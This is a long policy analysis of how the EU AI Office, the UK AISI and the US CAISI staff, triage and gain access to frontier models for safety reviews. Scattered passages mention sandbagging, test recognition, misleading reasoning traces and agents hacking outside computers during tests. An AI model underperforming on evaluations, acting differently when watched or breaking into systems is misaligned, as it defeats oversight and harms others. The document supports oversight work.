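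A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the delay. If AI models arrive at random and review times vary widely around an average of 12 weeks, the 8 teams can handle 24 arrivals a year with an average wait of about 2 weeks. With 30 arrivals a year, the teams are busy 94% of the time and the average wait eventually reaches about 19 weeks. More uniform review times would shorten both waits, but waits would still rise sharply as the teams neared full use. An agency that budgets for full use of its staff should therefore expect a long queue.

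### Changing the threshold or the review time

The next table again assumes 8 teams and uses Kumar and Manning's median arrivals for 2027. The final column gives the number of staff needed to keep utilisation at or below 75% if reviews take 12 weeks, rounded up to whole teams of 5.

| Threshold | New models in 2027 | Utilisation, 6-week reviews | Utilisation, 12-week reviews | Utilisation, 24-week reviews | Staff needed |
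|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 16 | 25% | 50% | 100% | 30 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 23 | 36% | 72% | 144% | 40 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 40 | 63% | 125% | 250% | 70 |

Doubling the review time raises the budget more than lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP does. A legislature that sets the threshold without specifying what a review consists of therefore leaves the larger part of the budget undecided.

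The forecast is also too uncertain for a single staffing figure. For the EU's threshold, Kumar and Manning's range implies about 25 new models in 2027 at the low end and 82 at the high end. At 12 weeks a review, an agency would need 45 staff for the low end and 140 for the high end. It can't easily hire 95 extra people in the year it discovers it needs them, so it has to decide in advance whether it would rather risk having too many staff or too few.

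Updates can overwhelm an agency even if there are few new models. Suppose each of 24 new models has two substantial updates in a year, and each update takes a team 3 weeks to review. The new models need 288 team-weeks and the updates need 144, for a total of 432, but the 8 teams have only 384.

### How long an evaluation takes and what it costs

There are few published figures on how long real evaluations take or what they cost, so 12 weeks is an assumption. A total such as CAISI's 40 completed evaluations isn't enough to estimate either, because one evaluation might be a single test and another a study of several dangerous abilities.

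One published figure suggests a minimum length for a review. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, models rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models work on their own "for weeks at a time". If one run takes three weeks, a six-week review has time for only one repeat, with none left to prepare the runs or interpret the results. Hiring more people wouldn't shorten the run. As models become able to work longer, tests of their full ability are likely to take longer too.

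Staff cost is easier to estimate. Five people working for 12 weeks is 60 person-weeks, or 1.25 working years. If each person costs the agency $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, again an illustrative figure, one review costs about $310,000 before computing costs. Long tests add to this because the agency or the developer must pay for the chips that run the model.

A review must also finish while its findings are still useful. The top-scoring model on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Only two of the 17 new leaders, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, led for more than 12 weeks, although the latest still led when the data ended. A 12-week review that begins on release day will therefore usually end after a more capable model has appeared.

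The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates the pace because Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Epoch AI notes that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several of the leads. A model also doesn't become harmless when another overtakes it, since people go on using it. The comparison is a better reason to start reviews early than to speed them up. In the EU, a developer's notification can reach the Commission well before release, and reviewers could use that time to prepare their tests.

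### Sorting models into tiers

An agency with more models than it can fully review has to give some of them less attention. Kumar and Manning suggest responding to growing numbers of models either by setting lighter requirements for less risky ones and adding regulatory capacity, or by excluding some models altogether. Triage applies lighter treatment to the agency's own work, so that less risky models get a less thorough review.

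With 40 arrivals, the 8 illustrative teams might divide them like this:

| Tier | What reviewers do | Team-weeks per model | Models | Team-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Run their own tests for several dangerous abilities and examine the safeguards | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Short review | Repeat a few of the developer's tests and examine what has changed | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Paperwork only | Read the developer's documents and ask questions | 1 | 8 | 8 |

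The total is 296 of the 384 available team-weeks, so utilisation falls from 125% to 77%. Almost all of the saving comes from the 20 models that avoid a full review, so deciding which models avoid one is the most important judgement in the process.

The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, resembled a division of this kind. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security and external evaluations and went to recipients including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Written questions let the office contact many companies at once, and it can then evaluate models itself if the answers are insufficient.

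Compute alone is a poor basis for sorting the queue, since every model in it has already crossed the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations, to identify the most capable models, and with the number of users, to identify the most widely used. User numbers don't exist before release, so an agency would sort first by capability and revisit the decision once people start using the model. It should also consider whether anyone can download the model, because a developer can't recall downloaded copies.

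The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance. Its signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. An agency could likewise start with a simple check and stop there only if the result is conclusive. An ambiguous result would move the model up a tier.

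The code also lightens some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* mentions an exception from publishing summaries, and the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes one from independent external evaluation. Similarity depends partly on benchmark results. An agency could sort updates in the same way, but it should compare each version with the last one that received a full review. If reviewers compared each version only with the one before, they could approve every step as minor and never test the accumulated change. On Epoch AI's index, for example, the uncertainty ranges of each GPT-5 version and its immediate successor overlap, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but the ranges of GPT-5, which scores 150.0, and GPT-5.5, which scores 158.6, don't quite overlap.

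Sorting mistakes are most dangerous when they put a dangerous model in the lightest tier. Suppose 4 of the 40 models are dangerous, and a full review detects 90% of dangerous models. If the agency could fully review all 40, it would miss an average of 0.4 dangerous models a year. Now suppose it fully reviews three of the dangerous models and sends the fourth to the paperwork tier, where officials have a 10% chance of noticing the danger. It would then miss an average of 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 a year, three times as many. The agency is also unlikely to discover its mistake, since none of its staff has tested the model.

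One safeguard is to fully review a random sample of models from the lightest tier. Auditing one of the 8 each year would add 11 team-weeks and bring utilisation to 80%. It would catch the dangerous model in this example only about one time in nine. Over several years, though, the results would give the agency some evidence of how often it puts models in the wrong tier. Developers also couldn't count on a favourable first impression to avoid testing.

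Outside reports can also prompt the agency to move a model up. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people with inside knowledge of a developer, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Members of the public can't use the AI Office's general complaints tool to report model developers for breaching their own duties, because the tool excludes those breaches. Compute forecasts don't include the work that each credible report creates. After the random audit, the 8 teams would have 77 team-weeks left in the year, enough for six unplanned full reviews, but using all of that time would bring back the long waits.

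## Recruiting, paying and keeping technical staff

The workload estimates above assume 40 technical staff whom the agency already employs and can assign to any model. In practice, an agency has to recruit these people, often in competition with the companies whose models it reviews, and one specialist can rarely stand in for another. For example, a review that depends on whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen needs a biologist, and extra programmers can't fill that role.

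### Skills a review team needs

The AI Office's first hiring round, in March 2024, gives an idea of the range of skills needed. ERA Portal Austria (2024) lists research scientists, computer scientists, software and data engineers, and hardware specialists, and mentions experience of testing models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *the ai office is hiring* says recruits would join "multi-disciplinary case teams" to investigate possible breaches of the AI Act. The table shows what each skill contributes to a review and how far an agency could rely on outside experts for it.

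| Skill | Use in a review | Can the agency borrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Running the model, drawing out its full ability and interpreting its output | Rarely, because every review needs it |
| Cyber security | Testing whether the model can break into computer systems | Partly, from a national cyber agency |
| Biology and chemistry | Writing test questions and judging whether the answers would help someone make a weapon | Mostly, from health, energy or defence bodies |
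| Statistics | Deciding how many test runs are enough and how much a score may vary by chance | Partly; a university can help design the tests, but staff must interpret each result |
| Law | Drafting demands for information and decisions that will survive a court challenge | Partly, from the parent department's lawyers |
| Secure computing | Running an unreleased model without leaking it or letting it reach outside systems | Partly; another agency may have a suitable facility |

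Subject knowledge is the easiest expertise to borrow from other agencies. IFP, an American think tank, expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the departments of Homeland Security and Energy, which have relevant expertise. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission in a similar way.

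The agency needs machine-learning engineers most. A model's score increasingly depends on the software around it, so evaluators have to try different set-ups to find the one that works best. They then have to read the model's working, which can run to hundreds of pages. IFP points out that a model may have solved a problem by brute force, or may have failed only because the question was faulty. Someone who joins for a month is unlikely to know the agency's tests well enough to notice either.

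### Staff, budgets and powers of the three agencies

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 (2026, before August) | About 250 (August 2025) | Perhaps 40, judging by its budget (2026) |
| Technical staff | Most of the safety unit's 37 people (August 2026), and some in other units | About 90 (August 2025) | Probably most of the total |
| Budget | €46.5 million (reported in 2025) | About £66 million a year (September 2026) | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan (2026) |
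| Legal mandate | Enforces the AI Act; can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines since August 2026 | No statutory powers over developers | No statutory powers over developers; a House panel advanced a bill to establish it in law in June 2026 |

AISI's staff numbers and the AI Office's budget come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which describes the situation in autumn 2025. Mint's *AI oversight* gives AISI's annual budget and adds that AISI received £240 million in 2025, which must therefore cover several years. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026. That is almost two years' funding at the current rate. In the same budget, the government gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents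 involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit will probably want to hire some of the same people as AISI.

CAISI's headcount is an estimate. IFP estimates that one employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and that CAISI's 2026 budget is about $15 million, including the loan. If CAISI spent all of this on staff, it could employ about 43 people. Staff borrowed from other agencies would raise that number, and spending on computing would lower it.

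The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI Office do different work, so the table is an imperfect guide to how much better equipped AISI is. AISI's website features a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people, which is valuable but not a review of any one model. The AI Office's 140 people include a unit for AI and robotics research and others with little to do with dangerous models. The AI Office's safety unit and AISI's 90 technical staff are more comparable. The safety unit has fewer than half as many people, even though the AI Office is the body with the legal powers.

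### How many reviewers the AI Office has

Published staff counts for the safety unit, known as A3, range from 36 to over 40. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the lowest count. Days later, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account of a Politico report, put it at 37.

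The gap between 37 and "over 40" could reflect departures, since tportal names one specialist, Wout Schellaert, who had joined in early 2025 and had already left. Virkkunen's figure may also include temporary or seconded staff whom the press left out. Either way, 37 is the safer figure for estimating how many reviews the unit can do, though it still overstates the number of reviewers because not everyone in the unit reviews models. For example, the European Commission's *Administrative Agent* (2025) advertised an administrative post in the unit.

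Lawyers and policy staff in the regulation and compliance unit, A2, also work on enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units together, which leaves about 34 for A2.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers approximately 40 contract posts spread over 2027, but only if the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034 provide the money. The Commission may also postpone or stop the recruitment. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report from that summer, described the office as expanding by "an additional 38 people". That figure probably refers to the planned posts or the existing unit, rather than to recruits who started work in August.

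### Why the EU hires slowly

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found AI Office vacancies offering between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, so these are good salaries by most standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The Commission's fixed pay scales also leave it little room to raise an offer for an outstanding engineer.

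Applicants must be citizens of an EU country, which rules out many people who would accept the pay. A British or Indian researcher who has lived in Paris for ten years can't apply. Contract staff must also be competent in two EU languages and pass a general selection test, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that few EU nationals have the necessary skills and that those who do often move to the United States or cities such as London and Paris.

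The Commission is also under pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he thought this was a political preference rather than a rule. But the preference appears in the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice for the compliance unit that refers to a list of underrepresented member states. The notice for an administrative job in the safety unit also refers to such a list. Even a mild preference makes hiring harder when only a handful of people are qualified.

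The hiring procedure also takes months. Applicants in the March 2024 round could expect interviews in late spring and a start in autumn at the earliest. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Senior posts took longer still. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. Euronews (2025) found it still vacant in May 2025, and Transformer found the same that autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

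Technical staff who join the European AI Office may not be able to stay. According to the University of Groningen's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office*, the 2024 contracts initially ran for one year and could last at most six. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in its two rounds that year. Unless they find another kind of post, they will have to leave from about autumn 2030, when they will be the office's most experienced reviewers.

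### Recruitment since autumn 2025

The office has grown since Transformer's report, but more slowly than it planned. At the time, it had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160. Virkkunen's figure of more than 140 suggests a net gain of fewer than half the planned 35.

A larger recruitment began in autumn 2026. insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*, a Greek news report, describes a competition for 240 AI specialists and 254 cybersecurity specialists across EU bodies. Starting pay is €8,911 a month, above the €4,100 to €8,600 range for legal and policy officers given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). The higher pay partly addresses the complaint about salaries.

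The competition does less to speed up hiring. Applications closed on 13 October 2026, and every candidate then had to take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, followed by a multiple-choice test in their field and a written test. None of these tests involves evaluating a model. The new specialists will also be shared among many employers, so the AI Office may get only a few of the 240. Neither this competition nor the 40 contract posts could have given the office more reviewers by the end of 2026.

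### What AISI did differently

AISI reached about 250 staff within two years of its launch in 2023. It paid more than usual civil service rates and accepted applicants of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget.

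AISI's early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, who could help attract others. The AI Office has also had some success, hiring Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, but at least two of its staff moved in the other direction in 2025. AISI had several advantages at once, so it's hard to tell which mattered most. The EU would probably gain most by relaxing its citizenship rule, because higher pay can't attract people who aren't allowed to apply.

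AISI also had an advantage in recruiting because it has no law to enforce, so it could hire researchers to do only research. A regulator needs researchers who will also spend part of their time on case files, deadlines and appeals, and some excellent researchers don't want that work.

### Proposals for more staff

In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, asked for over 200 staff in units A2 and A3 by the end of 2025. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) compared the roughly 30 people in the office who worked on the Act with AISI's staff of more than 150. He also noted that Virkkunen had promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act, and wanted the same for AI. He therefore based his number on comparisons with other teams rather than on an estimate of the work. The two units had about a third of that number in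 August 2026, and would have about 111 people if the Commission filled all 40 posts in 2027 and nobody left.

A second proposal is for fewer people and a later deadline. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts urged the Commission in an open letter to raise its capacity to 160 people by 2030. The item compares this with the existing 36, so the 160 appear to be supervisors of advanced models alone, whereas Voss's 200 include the compliance unit. This target is also separate from the AI Office's goal of employing 160 people across the whole office by the end of 2025.

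AI Founders gives no calculation behind the figure, but it can be checked with the earlier workload method. If 48 models a year cross the EU's threshold, as Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies for 2028, 12-week reviews would fully occupy 12 teams of five, or 60 technical staff. An agency would need 80 to keep utilisation at 75% and avoid long queues, or 160 if reviews took 24 weeks. The think tanks' figure is therefore reasonable for long reviews but higher than short ones require.

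IFP listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI, estimated the staff, computing and other costs of each, and consulted people at leading evaluation organisations. It estimated that a limited version of CAISI, able to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, and that a version equipped for every task would cost $84 million. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, close to the cost of the limited version. The House bill would authorise funding for CAISI, according to Roll Call, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

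Less than half of the $84 million is for testing models. IFP allots $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field. The rest goes to bringing experts into government, representing the United States in standards bodies, coordinating with industry, and support. A legislature that wanted CAISI only to review flagged models could spend less.

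The cost of testing a model doesn't rise with the size of the country that tests it, so one of IFP's comparisons is weak. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. The task-by-task estimate is better evidence, but IFP also checked the staffing levels in that estimate against AISI's, so AISI's size doesn't independently support it.

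### The case against counting heads

Some people who want stronger supervision doubt that headcount is the right target. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on EU AI policy, argues, according to tportal, that the Commission needs a different administrative approach as well as more resources, with competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. A more serious objection is that, given the small pool of qualified EU nationals Pal describes, an office ordered to reach 160 people quickly may fill its posts with whoever is available. A hundred officials who can only read documents may learn less about a model than twenty engineers who can test it.

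The work may also need fewer people than the larger estimates imply. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their own models, so the office could repeat a sample of their tests instead of starting from nothing. IFP itself expects that evaluations can be used for many years before they need major updates, and that the people who built them can then move to other work.

These are good reasons to count people who can run an evaluation rather than total staff, but they don't show that the present safety unit is large enough. If all 37 of its people reviewed models in teams of five, nobody would be left to write guidance or prepare a court case. The seven teams could complete 28 full 12-week reviews a year, against a forecast of 40 new models in 2027. The earlier scheme for sorting models into tiers would cut the work to 296 team-weeks a year, and seven teams could supply 336. But with only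 30 reviewers, the unit would have 288 team-weeks and would fall behind even with the sorting.

### Substitutes for permanent staff

Secondments bring in experts without a long hiring process. American agencies can borrow staff from universities and other outside bodies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, or from each other while the lending agency keeps paying their salary. IFP calls such measures piecemeal and thinks they wouldn't be enough even for the $26 million version of CAISI. The main problem is turnover. A specialist who stays for a 48-week working year and spends the first 12 weeks learning the agency's methods has time for three 12-week reviews, after which the agency has to train someone else. If the specialist comes from an AI developer, the agency also has to manage a conflict of interest.

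No plausible government salary would match the highest offers from industry, so special pay helps most with people who already want to work for the government but can't take too large a pay cut. IFP bases its estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology can pay senior scientists more. Adding $100,000 to the salaries of 40 people would cost $4 million a year, which is over a quarter of CAISI's present budget but only about 5% of the $84 million version.

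Shared testing lets one institute use another's work. AISI has published a finding that DeepSeek V4-Pro performs about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the model is just below the EU's compute threshold, so the finding could help the Commission decide whether to designate it, without taking up Commission staff's time. But the Commission would have to defend in court a test it hadn't run, and AISI may have promised a developer to keep other results confidential. The partner may also stop sharing. CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations by August 2026, when members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News.

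The EU can also call on the 60 independent experts on its scientific panel, which held its first meeting shortly before August 2026. They can advise on methods and warn of new risks, but they aren't employees whom the office can assign to review a model for three months.

Automated evaluation saves the most time on tests that an agency repeats often. If running standard tests took 4 weeks of a 12-week review and automation cut that to 1 week, eight teams could complete about 42 reviews a year instead of 32. The other 8 weeks are harder to shorten because engineers still have to find the set-up in which a new model performs best and build new tests as models gain new abilities. An agency could use another AI model to read the hundreds of pages of output, but staff would have to check its work for mistakes, especially those it shares with the model under review.

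### Signs of understaffing

Long vacancies in senior posts are often the first sign of staffing problems that outsiders can see. The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, also ran the unit. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. A good manager can rely on specialists for technical advice if the unit has enough of them.

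CAISI has had difficulty keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of CAISI's parent institute then took over in addition to his own job. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to transfer another three senior officials. That would be a serious loss of experience for an organisation of perhaps 40 people, even if the three continue to work on AI.

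Late guidance is another sign of understaffing. Voss complained in 2024 that companies had waited months for the template they needed to summarise their training data. The Commission also began consulting on banned uses of AI only three months before the bans took effect. Delay can have other causes, such as a dispute over the content, so it is stronger evidence when several unrelated documents are late at once.

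The most worrying sign is a review that consists only of checking documents. An agency short of engineers can still report many completed reviews this way. AI Founders expects the EU's small team to enforce the rules selectively, in response to complaints. The AI Office's written requests in August 2026 were a reasonable first step for an office that had just gained its powers. If it had still tested no models itself a year later, a shortage of engineers would be one likely explanation. Outsiders could easily check this if the office published which tests its own staff ran for each review and how many weeks they spent on them.

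## Getting access to the model and testing it safely

Even a fully staffed review team can learn little about a model it can run only on the developer's terms. The results depend on which version the reviewers receive, how much of its workings they can see and whether the developer is watching them. Testing is also dangerous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An agency therefore needs a way to get access to models and a safe place to test them.

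### What each level of access reveals

At the lowest level of access, which every customer has, reviewers send requests through an interface (an API) and read the replies. They can establish how the released product responds to ordinary users, including how often it refuses, but not what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Suppose they ask 100 questions about producing a dangerous pathogen and receive 2 useful answers. The model may be unable to answer the other 98, or it may be able to answer most of them but refuse.

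When a model fails to answer dangerous questions through its public interface, reviewers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards are blocking the answers. They can find out by testing a version with the safeguards removed. Suppose they ask that version 100 such questions. If it answers 70 correctly, the model has the dangerous ability and public safety depends on the safeguards, so reviewers should spend their time on those. If it answers only 3 correctly, the safeguards make little difference and reviewers can move on to another risk.

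Reviewers can establish why a model succeeded or failed if they have its internal reasoning and logs. Many models write out intermediate steps that customers see only in part, and logs record each command a model issues. A model might score zero on a hacking task because it lacks the skill, because the test machine crashed, or because it recognised the test and held back. The written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, so reviewers should treat it as evidence rather than proof. It may also become less useful. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

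The weights are the parameters that training produced, and the source code is the software that runs them. With both, reviewers can fine-tune the model to find out how much it would cost someone to restore an ability that the developer had trained away. This test matters most for a model that anyone can download or that a criminal might steal. Reviewers can also check the model's internal activity for signs of hidden abilities, and compare files to confirm that they tested the version on sale.

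Training records include the training data, the computing logs and the intermediate versions of the model. Reviewers can use them to check whether test questions leaked into the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorization. The records may also show that the developer trained the model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. Reviewers would struggle to establish either from the weights alone. They can also use the computing logs to check the compute figure that caused the model to be flagged.

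Each level takes more staff time and exposes more of the developer's secrets. The second level is probably the best trade-off, because the developer often already has a version without safeguards and reviewers need no new equipment to use it. Weights are worth demanding when the answer depends on fine-tuning, or when reviewers have reason to doubt that they are testing the right version.

### The EU's route from a question to a test

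The Commission's powers to demand information and to evaluate a model are separate, and the full route through both has seven steps:

1. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer. It can skip this step.
2. The Commission sends a request for information under European Commission's *Article 91*. It can ask for the documents that the Act requires the developer to draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
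3. The developer replies. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they say.
4. The AI Office decides whether it has grounds to evaluate the model and consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.
5. The AI Office may hold another dialogue, this time about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.
6. The Commission issues a decision requesting access, with its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal.
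7. The developer provides access, and the Commission's staff or outside experts run the tests.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. It can assess compliance, but only if the answers to an information request were insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, without an earlier information request. The office could therefore go straight to step 4 if it had serious concerns about a model above the compute threshold. The phrase "in particular" also implies that it needn't wait for the panel.

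Neither article limits how long the Commission may take over its own steps, and consulting the Board could cause an unexpected delay. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected its next meeting in early March, so an evaluation that had to wait for a regular meeting could be delayed by more than three months. Article 92 requires only consultation, which could presumably happen in writing. It would help if the office agreed on a written procedure before it has an urgent case.

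### The same access as an employee

Article 92 mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". On its own, that wording would let a developer argue at length about what is appropriate. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted 13 days before the enforcement powers took effect, settles much of the argument in advance. Article 2 of the regulation allows the Commission to request:

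- access through an API;
- internal access;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction.

The Commission's access may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". If a company's own researchers use a version without safeguards, the Commission can ask for the same version, and the company can hardly claim that providing it is impossible. When a developer gives its staff a new tool for examining models, the Commission can request that too, without amending the regulation.

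Reviewers who can change the system's state can run experiments that no customer could. For example, they could pause a model halfway through a task, remove a sentence suggesting that the task is a test, and see whether the model behaves differently.

The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and volume, which affect how long testing takes. Suppose reviewers have 500 tasks and want 20 attempts at each, with an average attempt lasting an hour. That makes 10,000 hours of testing. If the developer allows 10 attempts to run at once, the tests take about six weeks, or half of the 12-week review assumed earlier. If it allows 100, they take just over four days. A developer could therefore comply with an access decision and still prevent a proper review by providing slow access. Article 2 also forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

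Under the same article, the Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model on them, or block those questions but not similar ones. Without logs, the developer is less able to do either, and the Commission can reuse the questions.

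However, developers also use the logs to notice when a model is doing something dangerous, so switching them off would leave that monitoring to the Commission's own staff. The staff would also find it hard to confirm from outside that the developer had stopped recording. Running the model on the Commission's own computers would give much better assurance.

The main limit on these powers is that the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission could justify asking for a model's weights to test how easily someone can fine-tune away its safeguards, but it would have trouble justifying the same request to check a copyright policy. Article 2's list doesn't include training records, but it isn't exhaustive, and the Commission can also request them under Article 91 if it needs them to assess compliance.

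### The first requests for information

The Commission first requested information under Article 91 in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers under the Act, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that, according to Virkkunen, the Commission had used its new powers that week.

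The August letters were binding, although their title, according to Mätzler, was "Simple request for information". They went to developers of general-purpose models, and under Article 91 such a developer "shall supply" the information. The European Commission's *Article 101* also permits fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request. The title makes the letters sound voluntary, and under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, as Mondaq explains, a company has no duty to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a false answer. Euractiv describes a second request as the next step if a company doesn't reply, with a fine possible after that. The Commission may intend to proceed this way, but Article 101 doesn't require a second request.

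Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the more than 30 companies mentioned earlier are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Probably only some of them had to answer questions about safety, since Mätzler says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission hasn't published how many companies received these additional questions.

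Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions were mainly about how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The answers could help the AI Office decide which models to test and what access to demand. The office would still have to check how reliable the answers are, and it can't tell from them whether a safeguard works.

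It's unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients of the Commission's information requests. Virkkunen said in August that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In September, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had still not said whether either company had received one. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a news agency report. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office acted after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

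The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said three days later that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the Commission was analysing the replies. By early December, the Commission had not announced any decision requesting access under Article 92.

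Eleven weeks passed between the first requests and Virkkunen's statement, almost as long as the illustrative 12-week review. By then, the Commission had not announced a test of its own. The delay is understandable for an office using a new power on more than 30 companies at once. But if the office always waits for written answers before it seeks access, its tests will start months late.

The same months showed how incomplete voluntary reporting can be. In late July, EU officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By November, Virkkunen was saying the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She thought companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e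 Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she is right, even an honest company may give an incomplete answer, and a bigger fine for false answers wouldn't solve the problem.

### Access by agreement

CAISI and AISI depend on developers' consent for access to models. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and testing before and after release. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities and let evaluators from other parts of the US government take part. CAISI often receives versions with reduced safeguards, which give it the second level of access. The announcement doesn't mention weights or training records, and it doesn't specify what a developer may refuse or how it can leave the agreement.

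| | EU AI Office | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | A decision under Article 92, or the developer's consent | The developer's consent | The developer's consent |
| Can the developer refuse a particular version or level of access? | Not lawfully, if the decision is valid | Yes, as far as the law is concerned | Yes, as far as the law is concerned |
| What happens if it withdraws? | The Commission can order access and fine the developer for refusing | No fine; CAISI loses its special access | No fine; AISI loses its special access |
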